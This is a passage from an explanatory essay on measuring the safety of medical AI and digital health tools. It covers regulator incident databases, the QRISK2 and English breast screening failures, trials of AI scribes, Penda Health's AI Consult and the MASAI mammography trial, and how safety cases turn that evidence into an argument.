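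A hospital's mortality ratio, which compares actual deaths with expected deaths, may reveal a hospital in serious trouble, but it is useless for judging one digital tool. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 deaths a year, exactly as many as expected, and 36 of them were avoidable. If it halves the avoidable deaths, its ratio falls from 100 to 98.2. If it does nothing for safety but its clinical coders raise the expected number by 5%, the ratio falls to about 95.

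### Reports to device regulators

Regulators also collect reports about named products. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they recurred. The FDA keeps the reports in a public database called MAUDE.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two kinds of product, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app, accounted for 594 of the reports. These products might go wrong more often than the others, or, as Babic and colleagues point out, their makers might equally be more diligent about reporting. Reports by hospital nurses are hard to interpret for the same reason.

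The reports also lack basic information. None recorded where the event took place, 73% did not state whether the reporter was a health professional (compared with 43% for medical devices in general), and 32% had no date for the event. Only two reports were classified under "death". In both, relatives had told the glucose monitor's maker that a user had died, and neither report linked the death to the device. A remote heart monitoring system had only two reports, both of emergency alerts that failed to reach the right people. A reader who ranked products by number of reports, or by deaths, would wrongly conclude that the glucose monitor was the greater concern.

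Some AI failures never qualify for a report. Suppose a tool gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out not to have it. That isn't a malfunction, because one in five such patients should not have the disease. But if the tool gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, and no single case would reveal the error. The FDA's system takes reports about individual events, so it misses errors that appear only in the aggregate. It also misses drift, where a tool becomes less accurate because its patients, or the link between their symptoms and their illnesses, have changed since its training. Doctors may also ignore a tool they find useless, and Babic and colleagues note that these doctors have no reason to report it.

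Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, tested how much can be inferred from a lack of reports in the databases. They searched for 903 AI devices in MAUDE and in the safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 826 of the devices, yet those 826 included 22 of the 43 devices that manufacturers had recalled.

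Recalls were about ten times as common among devices with a report or notice (21 of 77, or 27%) as among devices with neither (2.7%). Part of that difference may be circular, since a company that recalls a product will often issue a safety notice about it. A regulator could sensibly look first at the devices with reports, but a hospital could not treat an empty search result as reassurance, because about half of all recalls involved devices with no report or notice.

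Even searching regulators' databases for AI medical devices is difficult. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes adapting the search to each regulator's terminology and sorting the results partly by hand, because the naming systems for medical devices have no codes for AI. The researchers tried to automate the sorting with language-processing software, but it was not accurate enough. An outsider who wants to know what has gone wrong with one product has to do the same work.

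### The two missing numbers

Every method so far produces only a count of events. Calculating a rate also requires the number of times people used the tool, which MAUDE does not include. Twenty reports about a product that doctors used a million times would be a far better record than two reports about one they used a thousand times, but nobody could tell these cases apart from the database alone. Robotaxi companies that report crashes but not miles leave the same gap. In principle, the gap is easy to close for a digital tool because the software can log each use, but regulators would have to require companies to publish the logs.

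The other missing number is the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the tool or precaution. *Preventable harm* gives the example of blood clots in hospital patients. A hospital may introduce preventive treatment for everyone and see no fall in its rate of clots, partly because many clots happen despite the best care. The count would be the same whether the treatment did nothing or the patients that year were sicker and the treatment kept the rate from rising. Better logging does not help, because the hospital has no record of the same year without the treatment.

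In *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (1987), the organisational psychologist Karl Weick called reliability a "dynamic non-event", a phrase writers on safety have since applied to safety itself. It is a non-event because people see nothing happen when things go well. It is dynamic because people have to keep adjusting to small problems to prevent harm. A radiographer who notices a pacemaker on the scan of a patient who doesn't have one, and returns two swapped images to the right patients' records, has prevented harm and probably recorded nothing. If the hospital then cuts the radiographer's post because it has gone five years without an incident, it loses someone whose work was preventing incidents.

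### QRISK2: seven years of wrong scores

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a patient's chance of developing heart disease or having a stroke within ten years. GPs use it to decide which patients to offer statins. In April 2016 TPP, which makes the GP record system SystmOne, found that the version of QRISK2 built into SystmOne had been misreading some codes in patients' records. Some of the errors dated from 2009. They affected up to 270,000 patients, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016).

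The formula was sound. Geddes explained in *In full*, NHS England's letter to the affected practices, that the scores went wrong when the calculator was filled in automatically from the patient's record. GPs who cleared the form and typed in the details by hand got the right answer, as did anyone who used the online version. Tests suggested that the average error was fairly small, so the scores looked plausible. The main danger was to patients near the treatment threshold, a ten-year risk of 10% (20% until 2014), because a small error could put them on the wrong side of it.

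An error of this kind can hurt people for years without anyone filing an incident report. A man whose true risk is 12% but whose score is 9% goes without statins, and if he has a heart attack, nobody is surprised, because some people with a score of 9% do have heart attacks. MHRA (2016), a statement from the British regulator of medicines and devices, described the overall risk to the affected patients as low. That may well be right, but a low risk spread over 270,000 people can still cause considerable harm. If one in a thousand had a heart attack that correct treatment would have prevented, that would be 270 heart attacks across some 2,500 practices. With only about one for every nine practices, no GP would have seen a pattern.

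GP leaders told Pulse, a magazine for the profession, that pop-up messages had warned GPs of possible inaccuracy for some months before TPP switched the calculator off. The first lists of patients to review went back only to October 2015, Pulse reported, although the errors had begun six years earlier. In *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues cite doctors' need to review seven years of patients again as evidence that the risks of digital tools are real.

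Even afterwards, nobody could work out the full harm, because nobody knew what would have happened without the error, either to individual patients or across the population. TPP recalculated scores from patients' current records, so a higher score might reflect the old error or just the patient's increased age. Some patients taking statins now scored below 10%, but statins lower the score by lowering cholesterol. Geddes's letter advised doctors to tell these patients that nobody knew what their correct untreated score would be. They could carry on with the tablets or try stopping them.

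### The breast screening failure

On 2 May 2018 the Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that a computer algorithm failure had kept older women in England from getting their final invitation to breast screening since 2009. He estimated that 450,000 women had missed the invitation and that between 135 and 270 of them might have had their lives shortened (Hansard, 2018). He warned that the deaths figure came from a statistical model, not from reviews of patients. Within seven months, almost all of this account had been overturned.

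| Date in 2018 | Women affected | Lives possibly shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May, Hunt's first statement | 450,000 | 135 to 270 |
| June, after checks on the data | Up to 174,000 | Below 75 |
| December, after the independent review | About 122,000 on the official list; about 5,000 wrongly missed under the programme's own rules | 0 to 34 |

The June figures come from *Duncan Selbie's Friday message* (Selbie, 2018), written by the head of Public Health England, the agency that advised on the programme. By then the agency had written to 195,565 women (Hansard, 2018). The December estimate of deaths comes from *Independent Breast Screening Review* (Brine, 2018), the government's statement responding to the review of the same name.

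The early figures fell partly because the first one was deliberately cautious and included women who had died or moved. The later steep fall came when the account of the cause changed. The Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) found that the software had broadly worked as its designers intended. The programme had always invited women by year of birth, every three years, with the last invitation in the year they turned 68, 69 or 70, depending on when their area was screened. Some women therefore had their last scan at 67. In November 2013 officials wrote a new specification that required units to keep inviting women until they reached 71. The review concluded that they had written this by mistake. No minister decided on the change, and nobody altered the software or told the screening units to do anything differently.

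When Public Health England investigated in 2018, it treated a specification written in 2013 as the policy and applied it back to 2009. About 117,000 of the 122,000 women had "missed" a scan only by that standard. The review considered that the agency had wrongly told 129,000 of the women it contacted that they might have missed their final screening. Public Health England's *Internal PHE investigation into the national breast screening incident of 2018* (2018), published on the same day as the review, still used the 2013 specification and the figure of over 120,000.

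The existing checks had also missed the remaining failure, which affected the 5,000 women. Many of them were missed because staff had to type the same details into two awkward systems and sometimes made errors. Others passed the age limit while they waited because their unit was running late. A small number were excluded by a real fault in an algorithm that programmers added in 2009 for AgeX, a trial of screening outside the usual ages. When a batch of appointments spanned the new year, the algorithm could mistake a woman of 69 for a member of the trial's older group and exclude her. The company that maintained the software had queried the relevant date setting in 2009, and the government's product owner told it to leave the setting unchanged.

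The screening programme had many performance indicators, but they gave the age range as "53 to 70" without stating whether that ended on a woman's 70th birthday or the day before her 71st. The women who were not invited were also too small a share of the total to change the annual figures noticeably. Until 2016 the data were held in 82 separate databases, so no one could look at the country as a whole. Few patients reported the problem. Of 2,496 women who answered a survey for the review, 345 had realised before the publicity that they had not received an invitation, and 86 of those had told someone. The rest often assumed that they were too old, which was reasonable given the letters their screening units had sent them.

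The deaths figure shows how little anyone could have learned from individual cases. The protocol for the AgeX trial's long-term follow-up (2025) cites an expert panel's estimate that each invitation between 50 and 70 prevents about 6 breast cancer deaths per 10,000 women. That rate gives 270 deaths for 450,000 women, the top of Hunt's range, and 3 for 5,000 women. No doctor could distinguish those three from the women who would have died of breast cancer anyway. The average may not hold for the last invitation, since Cancer Research UK's *Breast screening error women need reassurance not misleading statistics* (2018) explains that the balance of benefit and harm is unclear for older women.

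This case suggests that publication alone does not always expose errors. The 2013 specification and the practice of the screening units were both public, but it seems that nobody compared them for four years. Officials finally found the mismatch through a national dataset, while they were looking for something else.

### Measuring more than past harm

Imperial College London's *Global State of Patient Safety 2023* (2023) criticises the available international indicators for being lagging indicators of harm rather than leading indicators of safety. Vincent, Burnett and Carthey had tried to address this problem a decade earlier in *The Measurement and Monitoring of Safety* (2013), a report for the Health Foundation, a British charity. They kept past harm as one thing to assess and added four others: how reliably staff and systems do what they should, whether care is safe today, whether the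 organisation is prepared for problems ahead, and whether it learns from what it finds.

The screening programme shows what measures other than counts of harm can add. Reliability there means inviting women every 36 months, and the review reported that at least one unit in five was missing that interval at any given time. That figure has a denominator, is available within months and can be calculated without tracing a death. Attention to current operations would have meant talking to the staff at some units who had invented extra checks so that no woman was missed. Those checks are an example of Weick's dynamic non-event, and a count of harm doesn't record them. Preparedness would have included asking what happens to a batch that runs over the new year. An organisation that learned well would have done more with the software company's query in 2009.

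For the X-ray tool, a hospital could measure how often a second reader looks at low-ranked scans within a day, ask radiologists each week what problems they have had to work around, practice responding to a software failure, and track how long the maker takes to fix a reported fault. These checks are useful long before the tool reaches 30,000 clean uses.

The framework does not convert any of these measures into a risk of harm. A hospital that raises its second-reader rate from 90% to 98% has probably become safer, but nobody can tell by how much without knowing what the second readers catch. Preparedness covers only the problems that somebody has thought of. Reliability also depends on a correct description of the job. A screening unit that followed the old rules perfectly in 2015 was fully reliable according to one document but failed according to another. None of the five parts shows whether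 patients do better with the tool than without it, which requires comparing patients who had it with similar patients who did not.

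## Tests and trials of medical AI before and during use

A controlled study can supply information that harm records lack. The researchers know how many times people used the tool, have similar cases without it for comparison, and check every case for errors or injuries instead of waiting for somebody to file a report. But a study covers a limited number of patients in one setting, usually with one version of the software. How much these limits restrict the conclusions depends on whether the researchers counted errors or injuries.

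### Errors in AI-written notes

An AI scribe drafts the clinical note from a recording of the consultation, and the doctor checks and signs it. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested the drafting step in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They gave GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, transcripts of mock GP consultations and varied its instructions over 18 experiments, each with 25 transcripts. Two doctors compared every sentence of the 450 notes with the transcript. They marked a sentence as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and recorded an omission if the note left out something clinically relevant. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

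The doctors found 191 hallucinations among 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and 1,712 omissions among 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). They graded an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Major errors made up 84 of the hallucinations (44%) and 286 of the omissions (17%). Almost a third of the hallucinations were negations, such as recording no allergies for a patient who had just named one. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, where the next clinician looks for instructions.

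These percentages look small partly because they are per sentence, while doctors sign whole notes. There was about one major hallucination for every five notes, and nearly two major omissions for every three notes. Error rates also varied widely between set-ups, which the averages don't show.

| Set-up, tried on 25 consultations | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
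| Structured instructions | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Extracting a list of facts before writing the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Structured instructions with stricter style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Output in fixed data fields, after several revisions | 2 | 0 | 54 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best set-ups make fewer errors than people do, citing an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. This comparison favours the software because it counts only the software's major errors but human errors of every severity. With stricter style rules, the model made 84 major and minor omissions, or 3.4 per note, which is not far below the four in human-written notes. Clinicians who wrote notes from the same kind of transcript hallucinated slightly more than the model but omitted less.

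The researchers also refined the instructions on the same consultations they used for scoring, which tends to make the best-scoring instructions look better than they are. Even without that problem, finding no major omissions in 25 notes is compatible with a true rate of 11%. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product they were improving.

In an earlier study, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, AI-written notes scored lower for patient safety than physicians' own notes (4.06 versus 4.50 out of 5). Few studies examine safety. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such research, cites a review of 30 studies of AI-written medical summaries, of which only one analysed the risk to patients and only two tested the software on data from elsewhere.

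### From errors to harm

An error in a note hurts a patient only if the doctor misses it, somebody relies on it, and an injury follows. Let m be the number of major errors per note, u the share that doctors leave uncorrected, and h the share of uncorrected errors that injure somebody. Then

harms per note = m × u × h

Asgari and colleagues put the rate of major hallucinations at about 0.19 per note. If doctors miss one in ten of these and one in a hundred of the missed ones causes injury, the tool injures about one patient per 5,400 notes. If doctors miss half and one in ten of those causes injury, it injures about one per 107 notes. The harm rate differs by a factor of 50 even though the error rate is the same.

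Asgari and colleagues then combined likelihood with severity, using a scheme based on medical device standards. But they measured likelihood by how often the error appeared in the notes, not how often a patient would be hurt. Their lowest category covered anything under 1%, which could still mean thousands of errors in a million notes.

Estimating u requires watching what clinicians do with the output. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examines an early version of AI Consult, an assistant built into the patient record system at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya. Clinicians pressed a button to get advice on the patient they were seeing. Physicians later read 1,469 of these consultations from 2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), most often an unsuitable drug.

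In 67 of those 115 cases (58%), the clinician followed the harmful advice fully or partly in the final notes. This is poor support for the common assurance that a clinician will catch the software's mistakes. Clinicians were less receptive to helpful advice. The reviewers had safety concerns about 547 of the original notes, but the tool's advice removed or reduced a risk in only 118 consultations.

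Follow-up reviews found no patient whom the advice had injured. Assuming the reviews would have caught every injury, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2 injuries per 1,000 consultations. Clinicians used the tool in 36,670 consultations over those three months, so if the sample was typical, up to 75 patients could have been injured. The 7.8% error rate is therefore at least 38 times the injury rate.

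### Missed cancers in breast screening

A randomised trial can measure what happens to patients without estimating each step between the use of AI and the outcome. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of MASAI, a trial in the Swedish breast screening programme. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported reading and 52,872 to standard reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

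The outcome was interval cancer, which Gommers and colleagues define as a primary breast cancer not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 cancers) and 1.76 without (about 93). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

MASAI, a non-inferiority trial, was designed to show, and did show, that AI-supported reading was not worse than standard reading by more than a margin fixed in advance. This is valuable because the AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes. But the trial did not show that AI prevents interval cancers, because its results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more of them.

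The panel correctly calls the 12% fall non-significant, but ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents it as an established reduction. By the formula for comparing two tools, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

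The number of interval cancers is also an imperfect measure of how many cancers readers missed. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* explains that some develop between screens, so no reader could have found them. A slow-growing cancer that readers miss may also not surface until the next screen, when finding it counts as a success.

The trial's other main measure, sensitivity, is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) gives 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. About two-thirds of that gain comes from finding more cancers at screening (6.4 per 1,000 women with AI, 5.0 without), and the rest from fewer interval cancers.

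On these figures, AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but prevented only about 0.2 interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screen. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for cancers that would never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks early detection of harmful cancers is the more likely explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The next screening round will be a better test, because it should find fewer cancers if AI had already caught them early.

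*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups among the first 80,033 women, despite the extra detection.

### A language-model assistant in live clinics

In January 2025 Penda rebuilt AI Consult to check every consultation automatically. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, though they can overrule it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given half the clinicians access to the tool. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had it rated the notes from 5,666 visits. After an introductory month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

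Diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from 57% to 49%. About half the patients still received faulty treatment by the raters' standard, but about 96% of those who answered a follow-up call eight days later felt better, since many common illnesses improve despite imperfect treatment.

Pairs of raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with agreement between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is no reason to dismiss the result, because random disagreement usually hides a real difference rather than creating a false one. A bigger concern is that the raters saw only the notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to write longer ones, so part of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used, funded the study, selected the raters and helped analyse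 the results.

The study provided little evidence about harm. Among patients who answered the call, 3.8% in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 24,000 answers per group, but the study had fewer than 8,000. How patients feel is also a doubtful measure of safety. Patients whose clinician had prescribed an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had received the treatment they wanted.

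Korom and colleagues relied on staff reports to identify serious harm, so their count has the usual weaknesses of incident reporting. Staff filed seven reports in the AI group and five in the other, including one death in each group. The software had generated red alerts in both fatal cases. One clinician had no access to the alerts, and the other may not have seen them because the display was still unreliable. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm.

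*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics that measured a patient outcome. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients under 103 clinicians, about half of whom had the tool. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
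|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 | 94 of 4,654 | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 patients | 17 patients | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |

For rare events, an odds ratio of 0.77 means about 23% fewer events. The raw treatment failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, and the estimate favours the tool only after adjustment for clinician and clinic. The adjustment is reasonable because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. But because the direction of the result depends on it, the trial does not settle whether the tool reduces treatment failures. As in the earlier study, the notes clearly improved without a clear improvement in patients' health.

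The tool may still have helped some patients. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinician, Njeri, who credits it with prompting her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home. The trial may also understate the tool's benefit. It began in the same chain of clinics four days after the previous rollout ended. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid mistakes before it flagged them, and some clinicians in the comparison group may have kept those habits.

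The trial's abstract describes the assistance as safe, and the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* repeats this. But in their discussion, Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and that finding no difference does not show the two groups were equally safe. The result for death or hospital admission is compatible with a 70% reduction in the odds or with almost a doubling.

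Independent reviewers attributed no serious injuries to the tool among the trial's 4,693 patients. The true rate could still be as high as about 6 in 10,000, or some 250 serious injuries a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. Simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

### Different patients, habits and software

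Only 1.5% of the patients in the Kenyan trial were over 55. English GPs see many older people who take several medicines, which makes a dangerous drug interaction more likely. In MASAI, most women were due for screening every 18 months to two years. England screens every three years, which gives a missed cancer longer to grow before the next scan. The scribe study began with written transcripts, so it could not detect speech recognition errors, such as a dose transcribed wrongly because a child was crying.

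Results also depend on how carefully people check the software. Asgari and colleagues paid doctors £5 a note to look for errors, but a GP at the end of a long clinic has to fit checking around other work. When Penda first introduced the automatic version of AI Consult, clinicians who could see the alerts left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who could not see them. Penda then fixed delays in the software, coached its clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The share fell to 20%, and the estimated reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%, so a hospital that bought the software without the coaching could expect a smaller reduction.

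The later trial used no extra incentives. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 42 unsafe or inappropriate, but they considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. In most of those cases, the clinician must have failed to follow sound advice. Once clinicians trust a tool, they may instead rely on it too much, for example by skimming the next note after 500 accurate ones. A twelve-week trial could easily miss that change.

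Software can change before a trial of it is published. MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara on women screened from 2021, and its results on interval cancer appeared in January 2026. Much of that delay is unavoidable when the outcome takes two years to observe. Penda chose GPT-4o before OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 and o3, and Korom and colleagues used both newer models to grade the notes in the study they published in July 2025. Penda can easily substitute a different model in AI Consult, but the trial's results would not automatically apply to it.

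A newer model will probably make fewer errors on average, but changes meant to improve software can make it worse. This happened in the scribe study when the software extracted the facts first.

Penda's software has a "shadow mode", in which it analyses real visits and logs its alerts without showing them to anyone. A hospital could run a new version this way for a few weeks and ask clinicians to review every case where its output differed from the old version's. That would reveal many new faults before anyone relied on the update, but it would not show how staff would respond to the new alerts.

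## How a safety case turns evidence into an argument

Trials of AI scribes have measured how often the software makes mistakes, but not how often doctors correct them or how often an uncorrected mistake hurts a patient. A safety case has to address all three, because its main claim is about harm to patients. Authors build one in a fairly standard order, which an invented example can illustrate. A group of GP practices wants to use an AI scribe in 1,000,000 consultations a year. One worry is that the scribe will leave a newly mentioned drug allergy out of the patient's note.

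### Building the argument

The author starts by defining the system, its use and its setting. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against treating the algorithm alone as the system, because a service also depends on the people who deliver it. Here the system includes the software, the doctor who checks and signs the note, and the record where later prescribers look up allergies. The use is drafting notes of appointments with adults, in English. Consultations through an interpreter are out of scope.

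The group then states its top claim, that omitted drug allergies will cause no more than one serious harm a year on average. "The scribe is safe" would be too vague to test. The group has to defend its limit to patients and regulators.

The author then looks for hazards and enters them in a hazard log, a running list of known hazards with their risk ratings and the measures taken against them. User feedback can reveal hazards. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed feedback from American clinicians and found signs of risk from transcription errors, especially in medication and treatment. The log also grows as the design develops, because safety measures can introduce new hazards. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, adding a fire suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay creates the hazard that the system itself might fail.

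For each hazard, the author splits the top claim into smaller claims that somebody can check. A missing allergy can hurt someone only if several steps all fail to catch it, so each step gets its own sub-claim. All the rates here are invented.

| Step | Assumed rate | Cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Patient mentions a new drug allergy | 2% of consultations | 20,000 |
| Scribe omits it from the draft | 3% of those | 600 |
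| Clinician misses the omission | 10% of those | 60 |
| Patient comes to serious harm | 1% of those | 0.6 |

The group should expect 0.6 serious harms a year, which satisfies the claim. But if clinicians miss half the omissions, 300 allergies a year go unrecorded and the expected number of serious harms rises to 3. The claim fails once clinicians miss more than about one omission in six.

Multiplying the rates works only if each one is measured on cases that got through the previous step. Suppose a patient mentions a penicillin allergy while putting on his coat. The scribe may well drop the remark, and the doctor may well forget it. How often doctors remember allergies in general would then be a poor guide to how often they catch the ones the scribe omits.

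The author then attaches evidence to each sub-claim. The group can count new allergies in a sample of recordings and compare drafts with transcripts to find the scribe's omissions. Hospital data on allergic patients who received the wrong drug might support the 1%. For the 10%, the group has only a policy that doctors must check every note before signing it, and nobody has measured how well doctors follow it. In the Kenyan study of AI Consult, clinicians at least partly followed 58% of the software's harmful recommendations. Spotting an omission is a different task from rejecting bad advice, but a miss rate of 50% is plausible.

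Doubling any of the four rates doubles the harm, but the clinician's check most needs evidence because the plausible range for its rate is wide, nothing supports the assumed value, and the check is the only safeguard between a faulty draft and the patient's record. The 1% is uncertain too, and a rise to 1.7% would also break the claim, but the group has little control over how badly a patient reacts to a drug. It can test and improve doctors' checking. A report of "no harm" would not have shown the group that it needed to do so.

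The author also records assumptions, doubts and residual risk. One assumption might be that doctors sign notes on the same day, while they still remember the patient. The residual risk is the expected 0.6 harms a year. Suppose a simple program could search each transcript for words such as "allergic" and make the doctor confirm what the note should contain. If it caught 80% of the omissions, the expected harms would fall to 0.12 a year. Under ALARP the group would have to add the program unless its cost were grossly disproportionate, even though the top claim already holds. But doctors who trusted the program might check less carefully. If they missed 50% of the remaining omissions instead of 10%, the expected harms would return to 0.6 a year.

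Finally, the author lists what would reopen the case, such as a new version of the software, shorter appointments, or an audit in which doctors missed more than 10% of omissions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many products use a language model from another company, and that company can change the model without notice. The practices could require notice in their contract and also run a fixed set of test recordings through the scribe every week to catch changes nobody told them about.

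### The same argument in two notations

Safety engineers often set out such arguments in a standard notation. In Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), a claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is something that establishes trustworthy facts, and an argument is the rule that connects them. In CAE, the allergy argument might read:

- **Claim:** Omitted drug allergies cause no more than one serious harm a year.
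- **Argument:** Harm requires four events in turn, so the expected number of harms is the number of consultations multiplied by the four rates.
- **Sub-claim 1:** Patients mention a new drug allergy in no more than 2% of consultations. *Evidence:* a count from recordings.
- **Sub-claim 2:** The scribe omits no more than 3% of them. *Evidence:* a comparison of drafts with transcripts.
- **Sub-claim 3:** Clinicians miss no more than 10% of the omissions. *Evidence:* none yet.
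- **Sub-claim 4:** No more than 1% of missed omissions lead to serious harm. *Evidence:* hospital data on allergic reactions.
- **Side-claim:** These four events are the only route from an omitted allergy to harm.

A side-claim states a condition the argument depends on. This one would be false if the scribe also sent its unchecked draft to a hospital as a referral letter. The hospital might then prescribe from the faulty letter even if the doctor corrected the GP record perfectly.

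Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) turns the same reasoning into a diagram. Each claim is a "goal" in a rectangle, the decision to follow the four events is a "strategy" in a parallelogram, and each piece of evidence is a "solution" in a circle. The scope, adults speaking English, is "context" in a rounded box beside the top goal. A small diamond under a goal means that its author has yet to support it, so the goal about clinicians' checks would have one. According to Feakins and colleagues, three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN by 2014.

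*Combining Software Evidence* (Weaver, Despotou and colleagues) explains that a notation lets developers see which evidence they need and lets reviewers judge whether the set is complete. The notation cannot stop an author from filling a gap with something irrelevant. If the group drew a circle marked "policy on checking notes" under the third goal, the diamond would disappear and the diagram would look finished.

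### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Bloomfield and Rushby have developed a stricter form of CAE called Assurance 2.0. In it, the sub-claims and side-claim together should logically guarantee the claim above them, so that any gap in the reasoning is easy to see. The method also separates a measurement from the conclusion the author wants to draw from it. For example, an author might start with the measured claim that doctors missed 10% of the omissions in a training exercise, and want to reach the useful claim that doctors miss 10% of omissions in ordinary clinics. That step needs an argument that doctors behave the same way in both settings.

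Assurance 2.0 also asks how well the evidence discriminates between a claim and its opposite. For a claim C and evidence E, one measure, due to the statistician I. J. Good, is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

The measure is zero if the evidence is equally likely whether or not the claim is true. We can use it to show how little we learn about the clinicians' check from a report of "no harm". Let C be the claim that doctors miss 10% of omissions, and suppose the only alternative is that they miss 50%.

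If staff traced every serious harm to the scribe, the chance of a year with no reports would be 55% under the first rate and 5% under the second. Good's measure, using natural logarithms, would be 2.4. But staff would probably trace few of them. For example, when a patient reacts badly to penicillin and the record lists no allergy, the reaction looks like bad luck. If staff traced one harm in ten, the chances of a year with no reports would be 94% and 74%, and the measure would fall to 0.24.

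An audit would give far better evidence. The practices could search transcripts for new allergies, find those missing from the scribe's drafts, and check whether the signed notes contained them. Four months of consultations should yield about 200 omissions. If doctors had missed 20 of them, Good's measure would be about 74. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would be about 6% to 15%, or 0.4 to 0.9 serious harms a year if the other rates are right. The practices could also correct the 20 records before anyone prescribed from them.

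### Recording the doubts

Assurance 2.0 requires authors to write down reasons their argument might be wrong, which are called "defeaters". *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes a rebutting defeater, which gives a reason to believe that a claim is false, from an undercutting defeater, which gives a reason to doubt it. If one practice found that its doctors had missed 9 of 15 omissions, that would rebut the 10% claim. The audit is open to an undercutting defeater, because a search of transcripts cannot find an allergy that speech recognition garbled. This doubt weakens the evidence that doctors miss at most 10% of omissions, without showing that they miss more. Listening to a sample of the original recordings could resolve it.

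An author must either refute each defeater with a separate argument and evidence or accept it as a residual risk. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend keeping refuted defeaters in the file so that a later reviewer with the same worry can see how the author dealt with it. They regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in this kind of work. A team that has spent a year on a scribe will naturally look for evidence that it works, and having to address defeaters makes the team look for problems too.

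*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes that confidence should depend on how many defeaters an author has considered and dealt with, and how serious they were. Seriousness matters because an author could easily inflate the number with weak objections. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends the better safeguard of having outsiders search for defeaters with the explicit aim of finding flaws. For the scribe, a hospital pharmacist might be a good choice, because she has no stake in the product and has probably seen what happens when an allergy is missing from a record.

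### Putting a probability on the whole argument

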